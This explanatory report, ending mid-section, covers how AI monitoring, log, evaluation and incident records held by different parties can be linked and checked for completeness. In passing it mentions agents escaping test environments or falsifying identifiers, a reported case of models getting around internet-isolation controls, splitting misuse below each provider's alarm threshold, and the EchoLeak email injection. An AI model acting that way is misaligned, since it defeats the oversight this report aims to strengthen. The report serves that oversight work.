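# Combining AI monitoring and evaluation records held by several parties: completeness and access

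## Which records exist, who holds them, and what overseers ask of them

Combining AI monitoring and evaluation records means using records that several parties keep separately to answer a question about what AI systems did. A record is any stored trace that serves oversight, such as a log entry, a test result, an alert or an incident report. Its holder is whoever possesses it. That may be the company that trained the model (the developer), the company whose computers run it (the host), the business that uses it in a product or an office (the deployer), an outside evaluator, a regulator, or the victim of an incident. An overseer is a party that asks a safety question but does not hold all the records needed to answer it. Regulators are the obvious overseers, but a developer tracing an incident through another company's servers is also one.

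The records are split among companies because several usually share the work of supplying AI, and each sees only the traffic that passes through its own systems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that signs of an incident can be spread across partner companies, cloud providers, downstream developers and the applications that use a model's output, and that no single actor can see them all. AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves through tools such as web browsers and code interpreters, make this problem worse because one run may involve many organisations. Investigators faced the problem in practice after the break-ins by agents in 2026. Monitoring methods are also unsettled, even within one company. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute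 of Standards and Technology, describes repeated calls from practitioners for guidance on how to monitor AI systems after release.

### The kinds of record and their holders

The simplest record is the usage log. When a customer sends a request to a hosted model, the host counts the input and output tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and often the tokens the model used for reasoning before it answered. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI while it runs, Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI all provide these counts. The host keeps the count for billing and returns it to the customer, so the only two parties to the transaction both have it. The count measures the volume of use and doesn't record what the customer asked.

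To see what happened in a model or agent run, an overseer needs the transcript, which is the full record of that run. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says a transcript should contain the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's prompt, web pages and other outside material the agent read, its reasoning text, its actions, and the traffic through the scaffolding, which is the software that feeds the model text and executes its tool calls. Timestamps and identifiers link these parts. Developers and deployers hold most of this material. Users generally do not see the reasoning text, but they may be the only ones who know which permissions they gave the agent on their own machines.

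A deployer that rents its model holds limited records. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) examines such a deployer and finds that it can log inputs, outputs and tool calls at its own gateway, if the contract allows, but gets no internal traces and cannot see the vendor's servers. The vendor may also change the model behind the service. Vendors keep some transcripts only briefly or not at all. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. They also report that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default.

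Monitor alerts come from programs, many of them AI models, that screen this traffic for harmful content or behaviour. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers: fast filters that work while the model answers, slower classifiers that re-examine flagged exchanges, and periodic reviews of aggregated logs. The alerts stay with the company that runs the monitor, and an outsider who obtained one would still need the transcript behind it to judge whether it was a false alarm. Alerts are also an incomplete record of what went wrong. Sidhu and colleagues cite Yan and colleagues (2025), who found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of production incidents in generative AI cloud services. Production incidents may not be safety incidents, so the figure is only a rough guide to what safety monitors miss.

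Evaluation results are the scores and transcripts of deliberate tests. Developers and outside evaluators each hold the results of the tests they ran. The British and American government institutes, for example, tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. Others depend on what the developer and evaluator choose to publish, because running the same test independently requires access to the same version of the model. Results from before release also leave out much of what happens later. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that users and deployers may afterwards retrain a system, connect it to new tools or build scaffolding that makes it act more independently.

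Incident reports differ in that someone has to write them. The author may be a provider with a legal duty to report, a user, an injured person or a journalist. Official templates usually cover the timeline, the systems involved, the likely cause and the harm. The European Commission's draft template concentrates on identifying the exact product and version, while the template from the OECD, the organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, covers the setting and the system's autonomy in more detail. Regulators receive the mandatory reports. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely on news articles and voluntary submissions, and Ezell and colleagues observe that these collections lack the activity logs, system details and tool information needed to establish a cause. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email make the assistant disclose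 confidential data. Public advisories describe the flaw, but without the assistant's logs and reasoning traces, outsiders cannot tell whether it mistook the email's hidden instructions for its user's or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

The remaining records are the server logs of a company that an agent attacks. Chan and colleagues note that the provider of a tool or service generally knows only the agent's outputs that concern its own service, while the deployer has access to all of them. The attacked company has a similarly limited view, but without the tool provider's business relationship. Its logs can contain the time, origin and content of each request that reached its machines, but they will not contain the agent's assigned task or what the agent did elsewhere.

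### Three types of information and the path of one request

In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) sort post-release information about AI systems into three types and identify who can usually supply each.

| Type of information | Question | Examples | Usual source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration and model usage | Who uses the model? | Volume of requests by sector or region; downtime | Model hosts |
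| Application usage | How do people use it? | Purpose of a request; degree of tool use; chat logs shared with consent | Application developers |
| Impact and incidents | What harm results? | Declined requests and closed accounts; incident reports | Observation of effects |

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still uses this scheme and places agents' activity logs under application usage. The scheme does not cover evaluation results from before release.

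Which party holds which types of record depends on the role each party plays. In Duolingo Max, for example, language learners interact with OpenAI's GPT-4. When a learner types a question, Duolingo, the application developer, has both the question and whatever it knows about the learner's account, and it passes the text to OpenAI. OpenAI, which developed the model and hosts it (possibly on rented servers), generates the usage record. But its customer is Duolingo, so OpenAI may be unable to tell which requests come from the same learner unless Duolingo sends an identifier. Users and application developers often expect privacy from a host, as Stein and colleagues note, although hosts may still process the data anonymously for safety monitoring and commercial reasons.

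The roles separate further with Mistral Large, which the French company Mistral developed and Microsoft hosts on its Azure cloud. Suppose a recruitment firm builds a tool on it to screen job applications. The firm knows who applied and what the tool recommended. Microsoft has the firm's account and the traffic that passed through its servers. Mistral knows how it trained and tested the model, but may have no record of the request. If the tool marks applicants down because of their names, a rejected applicant may have only the rejection letter. The firm has the decisions, Microsoft is best placed to check whether other customers' tools do the same, and Mistral has the training data that might explain it.

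This division of records among holders is called a partition. Here it follows the stages of the supply chain, but records can also be divided by customer, as when two hosts each serve half of an industry, or by time, as when one holder has last year's logs and another has this year's. Some arrangements have hardly any partition. With ChatGPT, for example, OpenAI is the developer, host and application provider. At the other extreme, anyone can run a model with openly published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on private hardware. Any records are then held by a great many small holders who are not on any overseer's list.

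### Four kinds of safety query

A safety query is a precise question to be answered from the records. There are four kinds, and what an overseer needs from the record holders depends a good deal on the kind.

Overseers can ask each host for a count, such as how many accounts it closed last quarter for attempted cyber attacks. Counts are the easiest information to request because each host can produce its own without showing anyone a transcript. They are also easy to influence, and Stein and colleagues warn that a duty to report misuse figures may give companies a reason to detect less misuse.

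Matching means determining whether records held by different parties concern the same thing. For example, an intrusion in a hospital's server log may belong to the same agent run as a tool call in a developer's transcript. Neither holder can determine this alone, and the two records can be connected only if they share something, such as a time, a network address or an identifier.

A sequence query concerns the order of events, such as whether a user had already withdrawn an agent's permission when the agent made a payment. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, uses a question like this to show where ordinary logs fall short. A log that records the action, its time and whether the system permitted it does not settle whether the authority behind it was still valid. For that, the record must also contain the grant of authority, its scope and any revocation, each with its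 time. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) similarly argues that incident reports on agents should describe the whole trajectory that led to the incident, including as much as possible of the text in the agent's context at each step. It acknowledges that collecting and storing so much material efficiently is still an unsolved problem.

The hardest claim to check is that something did not happen, for instance that no agent left its test environment. One contrary record refutes the claim, but confirming it takes records of every route out, for every agent, over the whole period, and those records must contain the right details. Janssen considers a similar question, whether protected data left a controlled environment. He observes that a log may record the event "data sent" without showing whether the data was protected or the destination was outside the environment, and that thousands more entries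 like it would not help. He supports his criterion by arguing from four worked cases, and has designed an experiment with expert panels to test it but reports no results yet.

### What it means for records to be complete

It is tempting to think of completeness as a property of an archive, which either has everything or does not. Database theory has a more useful notion. Razniewski (2014), in *Query-driven Data Completeness Management*, compares an ideal database Dⁱ, which contains every relevant fact, with the available database Dᵃ, which contains some of them. A query Q is complete when it returns the same answer over both:

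Q(Dᵃ) = Q(Dⁱ)

His example is a small school database. The ideal version contains five facts: John and Mary are students, John is male, Mary is female, and Bob, a teacher, is male. The available version omits that Mary is a student and that Bob is male. A query for all male students returns John from both versions, so the query is complete despite the gaps. But a query for the number of students returns one from the available version, when the correct answer is two.

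Completeness is how far the available records allow a given query to be answered correctly. Coverage is the share of relevant events that appear in those records, and high coverage does not guarantee completeness. Logs of 95% of agent runs may be enough for a rough count, but they cannot establish that no agent escaped. The completeness of a view, meaning the part or summary of a holder's records that an overseer may see, also depends on the query. A monthly total can be enough to count events, but it does not show their order.

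Razniewski's definition assumes that everything in the available database is true, so records may be missing but never false. Overseers cannot assume this when a record holder has something to hide. He also observes that missing records are generally invisible in the data itself, which applies here too. In his example, a fictional school administrator finds that top marks in mathematics at middle schools have fallen by 37% since a new teaching method was introduced. The schools report nothing unusual, and the apparent fall occurred because their data had not arrived yet. Similarly, if one host stopped sending misuse reports, overseers could mistake the drop in reports for a drop in misuse.

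*Complete Approximations of Incomplete Queries* (2024) gives an example in which a database can completely answer a question about primary-school pupils in the Italian district of Merano because it contains all the primary schools in the district and all the pupil records of those schools. Similarly, an overseer of AI agents needs to know that it has a full list of the places where the agents ran and full logs from each.

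### Why holders do not hand everything over

A central archive of every holder's records would serve completeness, but holders have reasons not to contribute. People put personal matters into prompts and expect them to stay private, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) warns that overly broad monitoring could become surveillance of legitimate users and researchers. Business customers worry about their own secrets. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of how to give cyber defenders access to powerful models, lists customer data, financial data and intellectual property among the things that inputs and outputs may expose. It adds that developers have a commercial incentive to win such customers by monitoring and retaining less. Hosts have trade secrets too, since usage figures by sector show competitors where the market has gaps. Details of successful misuse can help future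 attackers. Holders may also want to avoid liability, since a transcript that explains an incident may show who was at fault, and Ezell and colleagues say that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings. Overseers should trust this last motive least, though a holder can easily present it as concern for privacy.

Promises are less able to settle all these worries because of what Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, call the copy problem and the bundling problem. The copy problem is that anyone who receives a copy of a record can technically do anything with it, whatever the agreement was. The bundling problem is that it is hard to share one fact without revealing others attached to it. For example, a customer who shows a driving licence to prove her age also reveals her name and address. A transcript is an extreme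 case of bundling. An overseer may want to know whether an agent contacted a certain server, but the transcript that shows this also reveals a client's contract negotiations.

Protection against this has two parts. Input privacy means computing on records without anyone reading records that are not theirs. Output privacy means limiting what the answer reveals about individual records. A system can have the first without the second. Suppose several hospitals compute, without sharing their files, that exactly one of them had an agent leak patient data last month. No hospital has read another's records, but the one where the leak happened now knows that none of the others had one. If there are only two hospitals, the other one also knows where the leak happened.

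## Linking records held by different parties, and what is lost when they stay apart

Record linkage means matching records from different holders, such as a hospital's log of an intrusion and a deployer's transcript of an agent run. Statisticians developed it for files about people, such as hospital admissions, and much of it also applies to AI records. The holders agree on a format, use the same identifiers, align their clocks and then match the records.

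Stein and colleagues want governments to link incident reports with usage data because neither is very informative alone. Fifty incidents in a month are alarming if the model handled 10,000 requests, but much less so if it handled 100 million. Users report the incidents and the host supplies the request count, so an overseer can calculate the incident rate only if both sources name the model in the same way.

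### A shared format, shared identifiers and aligned clocks

Without an agreed format, one holder's "session" may be a whole conversation and another's a single request. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a format for the logs of agents that write software. Every log must contain an identifier for the session, the name and version of the scaffolding, and at least one event with its time. It may also record which session started this one, a stable identifier for the agent, the model the user requested and the model that answered. The two models can differ because a vendor's general model name may point to one dated version in June and another in July.

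The fields that would help most in linking records across companies are optional in this format. A log can omit the parent session, the agent and the model and still be valid, and two such logs from different companies would have little in common except their times. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells software for storing and distributing code, and they describe a design but do not report any use of it.

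Each company assigns its own account numbers, so two companies need another identifier that they both hold to recognise a shared customer, such as a company registration number or a verified email address. For some queries, the customer's sector is enough. Stein and colleagues suggest that hosts report volume of use by Standard Industrial Classification code, which government statisticians use to sort businesses by industry. An overseer could then compare AI use with employment in the same industry without learning who any customer is.

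Agents need identifiers that other companies can see. Stein and colleagues propose that agents send one to whoever they deal with, showing that an agent is at work and which developer is accountable. If the hospital's log and the deployer's transcript contained the same identifier, matching them would be a simple lookup. Delegation complicates this because a person may instruct a planning agent, which instructs a second agent, which calls a tool that calls a third. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) points out that existing authorisation software reduces such a chain to one member, typically the most recent caller. The hospital would then trace the intrusion to a tool provider and might get no further. Tallam proposes treating the whole chain as the agent's identity. This works for agents that follow the rules, but an agent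 breaking into a server may omit or falsify its identifier.

Clocks matter for sequence queries and also help with matching, since two records of one event should have nearly the same time. A common time notation removes confusion over time zones and date order, but it does not correct a wrong clock. Investigators can often find the error from the records themselves. Suppose the deployer's log shows an agent's request leaving at 12:00:00 and the hospital's log shows it arriving at 11:59:57. A request cannot arrive before it leaves, so the hospital's clock is at least three seconds behind the deployer's. The hospital's server replied at 11:59:58 by its own clock, and the deployer received the reply at 12:00:02, so by the same reasoning the hospital's clock is at most four seconds behind. An investigator can place both logs on one timeline with an uncertainty of one second. If two events, one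 from each log, appear less than a second apart, their order may remain unknown.

### Matching records that share no identifier

The simplest way to match records is by fixed rules. *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* describes how British hospital files link a patient's admissions over time with three successive rules based on combinations of health service number, date of birth, sex and postcode. Such rules produce few false matches, because different people seldom share a complete set of details. But they miss some true matches, since a single typing error can prevent one. A rule that compares email addresses would also miss a customer who registers with two AI developers under different addresses.

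Probabilistic matching treats each agreement or disagreement as evidence and adds it up. It uses two probabilities for each field, which *Privacy preserving linkage using multiple match-keys* defines as follows. The m-probability is the chance that two records of the same person agree on the field. It is below one because people move house and clerks make mistakes. The u-probability is the chance that records of two different people agree on it anyway. The field then contributes a weight to the pair:

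agreement: log₂(m/u)

disagreement: log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u))

The *IWeb Administrator Guide* gives a base-2 logarithm for the weights used to remove duplicate records from Arizona's immunisation registry. These weights are easy to read because each point doubles the odds that the two records belong together.

Suppose two AI developers compare the billing postcodes of their business customers. Postcodes agree in 95% of record pairs for the same customer, so m = 0.95, and in 1% of pairs for different customers, so u = 0.01. Agreement is 95 times as likely when the customer is the same, which gives it a weight of log₂(95), or about 6.6. Disagreement has a weight of log₂(0.05/0.99), or about −4.3, which cuts the odds that the records match to roughly a twentieth of their previous value.

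A weight of 6.6 isn't enough to link two records, because false pairs vastly outnumber true ones. If each developer has the same 1,000 companies as customers, there are a million possible pairs and only 1,000 of them are true matches. The postcodes agree in 950 of the true pairs and 9,990 of the 999,000 false ones, so fewer than one in eleven of the agreeing pairs is a true match. A second field with the same probabilities raises the total weight to 13.1. About 903 true pairs and 100 false ones agree on both fields, so nine in ten of these are correct. This assumes that the two fields are independent. If the second field were the office's network address, companies in the same building would tend to agree on both, and the second agreement would add much less than 6.6.

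A field with few different values can never add much evidence that two records match, because a high weight requires a low u. *m and u values*, a tutorial on this method, gives an example in which agreement on month of birth is 11.9 times more common among true matches than among non-matches, for a weight of about 3.6. In AI records, the model's name is likewise a weak field. If a quarter of all runs use the same model, agreement on that model cannot have a weight above 2. An unusual file name or web address that appears in both a transcript and a victim's log is much stronger evidence.

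The holders also need values for m and u. *Probabilistic record linkage* notes that people who link files rarely know which pairs are true matches, so they estimate these probabilities, often from the files themselves. One common procedure alternates between guessing the matches and recalculating m and u from the guesses.

Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter turned this method into a formal theory in 1969. Their procedure adds up the weights for each pair of records and then links the pair, leaves it unlinked, or sets it aside as a possible link, which in practice a person usually reviews. *(Almost) all of entity resolution*, a survey of the field, sets out their main theorem. Once the user has set acceptable rates of false and missed matches, comparing the total weight with fixed thresholds meets those rates with the fewest pairs left as possible links. In safety work, the acceptable rates depend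 on how the matches will be used. An investigator looking for leads can tolerate many more false matches than a developer that closes accounts because of a match.

Missed matches between records cause one thing to be counted several times, and false matches cause several things to be counted as one, as *Assessing data linkage quality in cohort studies* explains for people in health records. Suppose a regulator receives 40 reports of break-ins from developers and 40 from victims, and 25 break-ins appear in both sets. The correct total is 55. If the regulator misses five of the matches, it counts 60, and if it instead adds five false ones, it counts 50. If it makes both mistakes, it gets 55 again even though five victims are linked to the wrong developer, so a correct total is weak evidence that the links are correct.

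*Reflections on modern methods*, a guide to bias from linkage errors, stresses that the distribution of errors matters as well as their rate, because even a few errors can distort a result if they are concentrated in the group under study. In medical files, errors often affect small groups of patients most. An additional reason to expect this problem in AI records is that people who misuse models try not to be recognised. A method that correctly links 99% of ordinary customers might link hardly any of those the overseer is looking for, who register under false names.

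When more than two parties hold records, one wrong link can join many unrelated records, because software usually assumes that if record A matches B and B matches C, all three belong together. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026), which tested matching methods on six datasets, found that single, weakly supported links chained together hundreds of unrelated records. For example, two groups of customers might be joined because one member of each used the same commercial privacy service and so had the same network address. Comparing representative records from both groups again before merging them gave the best overall results on four of the six datasets. Fixed vetoes that override the matching score also improved precision. An equivalent veto for AI records would block any link between a tool call and a run that ended before the call was made.

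### Four ways to arrange the records

The matching has to happen somewhere, and there are four basic layouts.

| Layout | What moves | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central pool | Every holder copies its records to one archive | Matching across all holders; questions nobody thought of in advance | One body has everything, and one breach exposes it |
| Trusted intermediary | Holders send selected records to a body that matches them and returns results | Matching between competitors | It finds only what the selected records contain |
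| Queries to each holder | The question goes out and each holder returns an answer | Counts that an overseer can add up | Nobody sees that two answers concern the same customer |
| Pairwise exchange | Two holders compare records directly | Tracing one incident from one company to the next | Patterns across three or more holders stay hidden |

Central pools are most useful when the overseer does not yet know what to ask, but they are also the arrangement that holders are least willing to join. A pool of summaries is easier to obtain. Stein and colleagues suggest that statistics on AI use could follow the model of Britain's Office for National Statistics, which receives aggregated data from payment companies. They also warn that voluntary arrangements can suffer from selection bias, since the companies that supply the most information may not be typical.

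An overseer can send a query to each holder without moving the records, and can ask further questions later. But the answers can only be added together if the holders understood the question in the same way and no event appears in two answers. If three hosts closed 40, 30 and 20 accounts for attempted cyber attacks, they closed 90 accounts in total, but the number of attackers could be anything from one to 90, since one person may have opened many accounts at each host.

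An intermediary can remove such duplicates because it sees identifiers from all the hosts. An industry body could do this, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, is an obvious candidate. Cryptographic protocols can match two lists without anyone seeing both. Pairwise exchange needs no central body, but each pair of holders needs its own agreement, so the number of agreements grows quickly, and ten holders would need 45.

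Overseers can combine layouts to limit how much the holders hand over. An intermediary could match customer identifiers from all the developers, and the overseer could then request transcripts only for the cases that matched, so most transcripts would stay with their holders. But if the intermediary misses a match, that case drops out of the inquiry before anyone has read the evidence.

### What separate views can answer

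Even perfect matching cannot recover facts that the holders left out of their views. Database theory has an exact test for whether a set of views is enough to answer a query. Write D for all the records together, V(D) for the views that an overseer receives, and Q(D) for the correct answer. The views determine the query if, for any two possible sets of records D and D′:

if V(D) = V(D′), then Q(D) = Q(D′)

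Views are enough to answer a question exactly when any two sets of records that look the same through them also give the same answer. *Datalog Rewritings of Regular Path Queries using Views* (2015) gives an equivalent condition, that some function computes the answer from the views alone. To show that the views are not enough, one only needs to find two possible histories that produce the same views but different answers. An overseer negotiating access can describe two such histories, one harmless and one dangerous, to show that the view on offer cannot settle the question.

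*Balancing expressiveness and inexpressiveness in view design* (Benedikt, Bourhis and colleagues, 2020) applies the test to holders that each publish a view of their own records and cannot publish a joint one. It distinguishes views that always determine the answer to a query from views that determine it for one particular set of records. Suppose two developers each report how many customers they flagged, and an overseer wants to know how many customers both of them flagged. The two counts do not determine this in general, but if one developer flagged nobody, the answer is zero. An overseer may therefore get a definite answer from views that are usually inadequate.

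Benedikt and colleagues' main example concerns a health agency that holds patients' treatments and another agency that holds patients' ages. Researchers want to know which treatments occur with which ages. Benedikt and colleagues prove that, to answer this, the agencies must reveal at least a list of patient numbers with treatments and a list of patient numbers with ages. Anyone who reads the lists therefore learns which patient number had which treatment, although the researchers never asked for that. The agencies can't avoid this by publishing a different function of their records if the function involves no randomness and readers have unlimited computing power.

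The same reasoning applies to AI if a developer knows what users asked agents to do and a cloud host knows what damage each run caused. Finding out which requests lead to which damage would require both to publish their records with an identifier for each run. The proof covers only published views, so it does not rule out protocols in which the holders compute the answer together.

No program can decide, for every set of proposed views and every query, whether the views are enough to answer the query. *The Hunt for a Red Spider* (2015) proves this for conjunctive queries, a basic type that looks for combinations of records satisfying a list of conditions. *A Decidable Case of Query Determinacy* (2024) shows that a program can decide this when each view only selects rows and columns from a table. This is a practical reason for an overseer to ask holders for plain extracts from their logs,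 such as the time, agent and destination of every outgoing request. It is easier to establish what a plain extract can answer than what an elaborate report can.

When the views do not determine a query, there may still be certain answers, which hold in every set of records consistent with the views. Suppose two developers have the same four customers, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood. One developer discloses that it flagged Alder, Birch and Cedar. The other discloses only that it flagged two of the four. At least one customer must be on both lists, because only Dogwood is missing from the first. But no particular customer is certain to be on both. An overseer could justifiably ask the second developer for more information, but could not yet justify taking action against Alder.

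Partial records, if they are true, can prove that an event happened but cannot prove that no such event happened. A certain answer is one that holds in every history consistent with the records. If one record shows an agent connecting to a forbidden server, every such history contains that connection. If no record shows one, the records are consistent both with a connection and with none, so the overseer cannot rule one out. Likewise, ten recorded escapes, with duplicates removed, prove that there were at least ten, but an upper limit requires something more, such as a statistical estimate of how many events are missing.

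Many accusations depend on something not having happened. One record can show that an agent made a payment, but showing that it paid without approval also requires establishing that no approval exists anywhere. For example, the deployer's log might show that a user withdrew the agent's permission at 10:00 and that the agent paid at 10:05. If a manager restored the permission at 10:03 through another company's system, the payment was legitimate. An overseer therefore needs complete records of approvals to establish some violations and complete records of actions to rule out others.

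Knowledge of how a system works can sometimes take the place of missing records. Tallam's design allows each agent in a chain to pass on only part of its own authority, and Tallam argues that even partial evidence then limits what the system can have done. If a surviving record shows that the first agent had no access to the payment system, no agent further down the chain had access either. The argument rests on the structure of the design, without a formal proof, and it holds only if the controls work. Kainan and Hershman recall that in July 2026 OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. When controls fail like this, a record of what an agent was permitted to do does not reliably show what it did.

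### Overlapping customers and activity below every alarm level

The gap between separate counts and a linked answer can be calculated. Suppose two developers have 100 customers in common. Developer A flags 30 of them for suspicious behaviour and developer B flags 20. If a and b are the numbers flagged and N is the number of shared customers, the overlap must lie between these limits:

max(0, a + b − N) ≤ overlap ≤ min(a, b)

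If developer A flagged 30 of 100 customers and developer B flagged 20, the number on both lists could be anywhere from zero to 20. It could be zero because 30 + 20 is less than 100, and it cannot exceed 20 because that is B's whole list. If the two developers' flags were unrelated, about six customers would be on both lists by chance, since 30% of 20 is six. An overlap of 20 would mean that A had also flagged every customer B found suspicious, which suggests that both had noticed the same misuse. An overlap of zero might mean that the developers were looking for different things.

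If an intermediary compares the developers' lists of 30 and 20 flagged customers and reports that they contain 45 different customers in total, the overseer can calculate that 30 + 20 − 45 = 5 customers appear on both lists, without seeing any names. Five is close to what chance would produce, so the overlap is not evidence that the two developers are detecting the same activity.

With three developers, one total is no longer enough to show how the lists overlap. If the developers flag 30, 20 and 10 customers and the combined list has 50 names, there are ten more flags than customers. Ten customers could each appear on two lists, or five could each appear on all three, and those five might deserve much more urgent attention. The overseer would have to ask for the overlaps between pairs of developers, or for the number of customers on all three lists.

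Comparing developers' lists of flagged customers also cannot catch a customer who does too little at each developer to be flagged. Suppose each of three developers flags any customer who sends it 100 suspicious requests in a day. A customer could send 99 to each, or 297 in total, without being flagged. Researchers have found that people can split a harmful task across several models so that no single provider sees all of it.

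If three developers each raise an alarm at 100 requests, a customer who splits 100 requests among them triggers no alarm, so sharing alarms would not help. The developers would have to share counts from below the alarm level and match the customers behind them, most of whom will have done nothing wrong. They could instead each lower the alarm to 34. This would catch every customer who sends 100 requests across the three, without any exchange of records, because at least one developer must receive 34 or more. But it would also flag everyone who sends between 34 and 99 requests to one developer and none to the others. Linking records can avoid flagging those customers, but it discloses some of their activity to whoever does the matching. If a customer uses a different name with each developer, the matching may fail and leave the total hidden.

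### Linking evaluation results

Linking evaluation results by model and test name can be misleading, though they seem easier to link than logs because they usually contain both names and a score. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites LLaMA 65B, a language model from Meta with reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. The difference came from the test harness, the software that puts the questions to the model and marks the answers. An overseer who thought the scores belonged to different versions of the model might have concluded that one version was far more capable.

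Two evaluators can both calculate correctly and still get different scores if they define the measure differently. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and some programs average the error over tokens while others average over words. Batzner and colleagues show that this difference alone gives Llama-2-7B a perplexity of 5.47 in one program and 8.79 in another, from the same total error.

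To make such differences visible, *Every Eval Ever* presents a common format for evaluation results, which has the same name and is maintained by the EvalEval Coalition of researchers. Each record describes one run of a test. It lists who ran the test, whether they developed the model, which model they used, how they accessed it, and settings such as the maximum answer length. It also includes the scores and how to interpret them, such as whether a higher score is better. An optional second file contains the results for each item, which for agents can include every tool call. Programs convert the output of three common harnesses, including Inspect AI from the UK's AI Security Institute, into this format.

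The project is a central pool. By May 2026 contributors had supplied more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 tests in 31 original formats. Every run has its own identifier, and the pool keeps conflicting results side by side. This avoids discarding evidence, but analysts who don't remove duplicates themselves may count the same run twice.

A common format cannot supply facts that nobody recorded. Batzner and colleagues find that the service or system that ran the model is missing or marked as unknown in 98% of the results, although the same model can behave differently on different services. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), whose system draws on the same pool, reports that 96.5% of combinations of model, test and measure lack at least one of the basic details needed to repeat the test. For tests of agents, none of the results include the evaluation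 plan or the limits on the run. In 180 cases where both developers and outsiders had reported on the same model and test, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic details on average and the developers supplied none.

Before comparing results, Reuel and colleagues had to match names such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". Their software looks up each name in a table of known variants, then tries again ignoring capital letters and punctuation. If that fails, it removes any ending that appears on a short list. It keeps names it still cannot match and marks them for a person to review. The team checked 200 names of each type by hand, and the software was correct for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of measures and only 77.4% of tests. These figures may be too high because the team developed the matching rules on the same collection.

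This error rate affects how to read their findings about the collection. They report that only one party had published a result for 98.2% of model-test pairs, which suggests that outsiders seldom check a developer's figures. But if the software treats two names for one test as different tests, it will miss cases where two parties did report on it. Among the rest, they could compare 181 groups of results from different organisations, and 51.9% of the groups differed by more than their 5% threshold. False matches between different tests would inflate that percentage, and the threshold doesn't account for chance variation between runs. The lack of independent results is so large that matching errors are unlikely to explain all of it, but the figure for disagreement is less secure.

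Results for individual questions can show why two scores differ. Batzner and colleagues repeated published tests of three models on 14 sets of questions from HELM, a Stanford University test collection, and compared the answers one by one. On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed, which is consistent with the randomness in how models choose words. On a reasoning test, one model's published answers were empty and had all scored zero, while the repeated run produced real answers with low scores. On another test, the two runs had no questions in common because the software had selected different examples under the same instructions. An overseer with only the averages could not have distinguished these cases.

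Item-level results matter for safety tests because two equal scores can hide different failures. Suppose two evaluators each put the same 100 dangerous requests to a model, and each finds that it complied with 20. The model may have complied with the same 20 requests both times or with 40 different ones. To find out, the evaluators have to match their requests, which they may not want to publish in case developers train models on them. Batzner and colleagues aligned test items by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the text. Evaluators could exchange hashes instead of the requests, but hashes only match exact copies, and anyone who can guess a request can check whether it was on the list.

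## What summaries, samples, reporting thresholds and added noise remove

Holders that won't hand over whole records can instead share totals, report only the alarms, send a sample, leave out small groups or add random noise to the figures. A smaller disclosure can be more useful than a larger one. For example, an exact total of zero would show that no agent reached a forbidden server, which a sample of a million log entries could not establish.

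### Totals

Suppose two outside evaluators put dangerous requests to models X and Y, and each reports how often the models failed by complying.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| First evaluator | 5 of 100 (5%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |
| Second evaluator | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |
| Both together | 305 of 1,100 (27.7%) | 115 of 1,100 (10.5%) |

Model X fails less often than Model Y at each evaluator, but more than twice as often in the combined results. This is Simpson's paradox, which arises here because the second evaluator uses harder requests and put most of them to X, while the first uses easier ones and put most of them to Y. The bottom row mainly reflects which evaluator ran most of each model's tests, and an overseer who saw only that row would choose Y as safer. With the four separate results, the overseer can weight both evaluators equally, which gives failure rates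 of 17.5% for X and 21.5% for Y.

A summary is sufficient for a query if someone who has only the summary can answer as well as someone who has all the records. For exact questions this is the same test as for views. Statisticians use a related test when the answer is an estimate. Suppose a model fails each of n runs independently, with the same unknown probability p. Any particular sequence of results with k failures then has the probability

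pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The formula does not depend on the order of the failures, so the order gives no information about p, and k and n are sufficient for estimating p.

This depends on p staying the same. If an update in June doubled the failure rate, the order of the results matters a great deal. A yearly total leaves out that order and can't show whether p changed, so an overseer may need the detailed records to check whether the total is enough.

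Some summaries are also easier to combine than others. Counts from several holders can be added together if no event appears twice, and the overall maximum is the largest of the holders' maximums, but an overall median can't be calculated from separate medians. For example, if one host takes a median of two days to close an account after a misuse alert and another takes four, the median for both is between two and four days, but the two figures aren't enough to calculate it. The hosts would have to report how many accounts they closed within one day, two days and so on.

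Totals can be strong evidence when they match the question. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025), a study of how restricted data affects audits of algorithms, describes a 2021 Dutch investigation into a system for detecting fraud in childcare benefits. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had no individual files and could not query the system. It had only confusion matrices, which are tables that count a system's right and wrong predictions, for each group of people. These were enough to compare outcomes between groups, and the comparison served in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination. The tables could not have shown which details in a family's file led to an accusation.

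### Reports that contain only alarms

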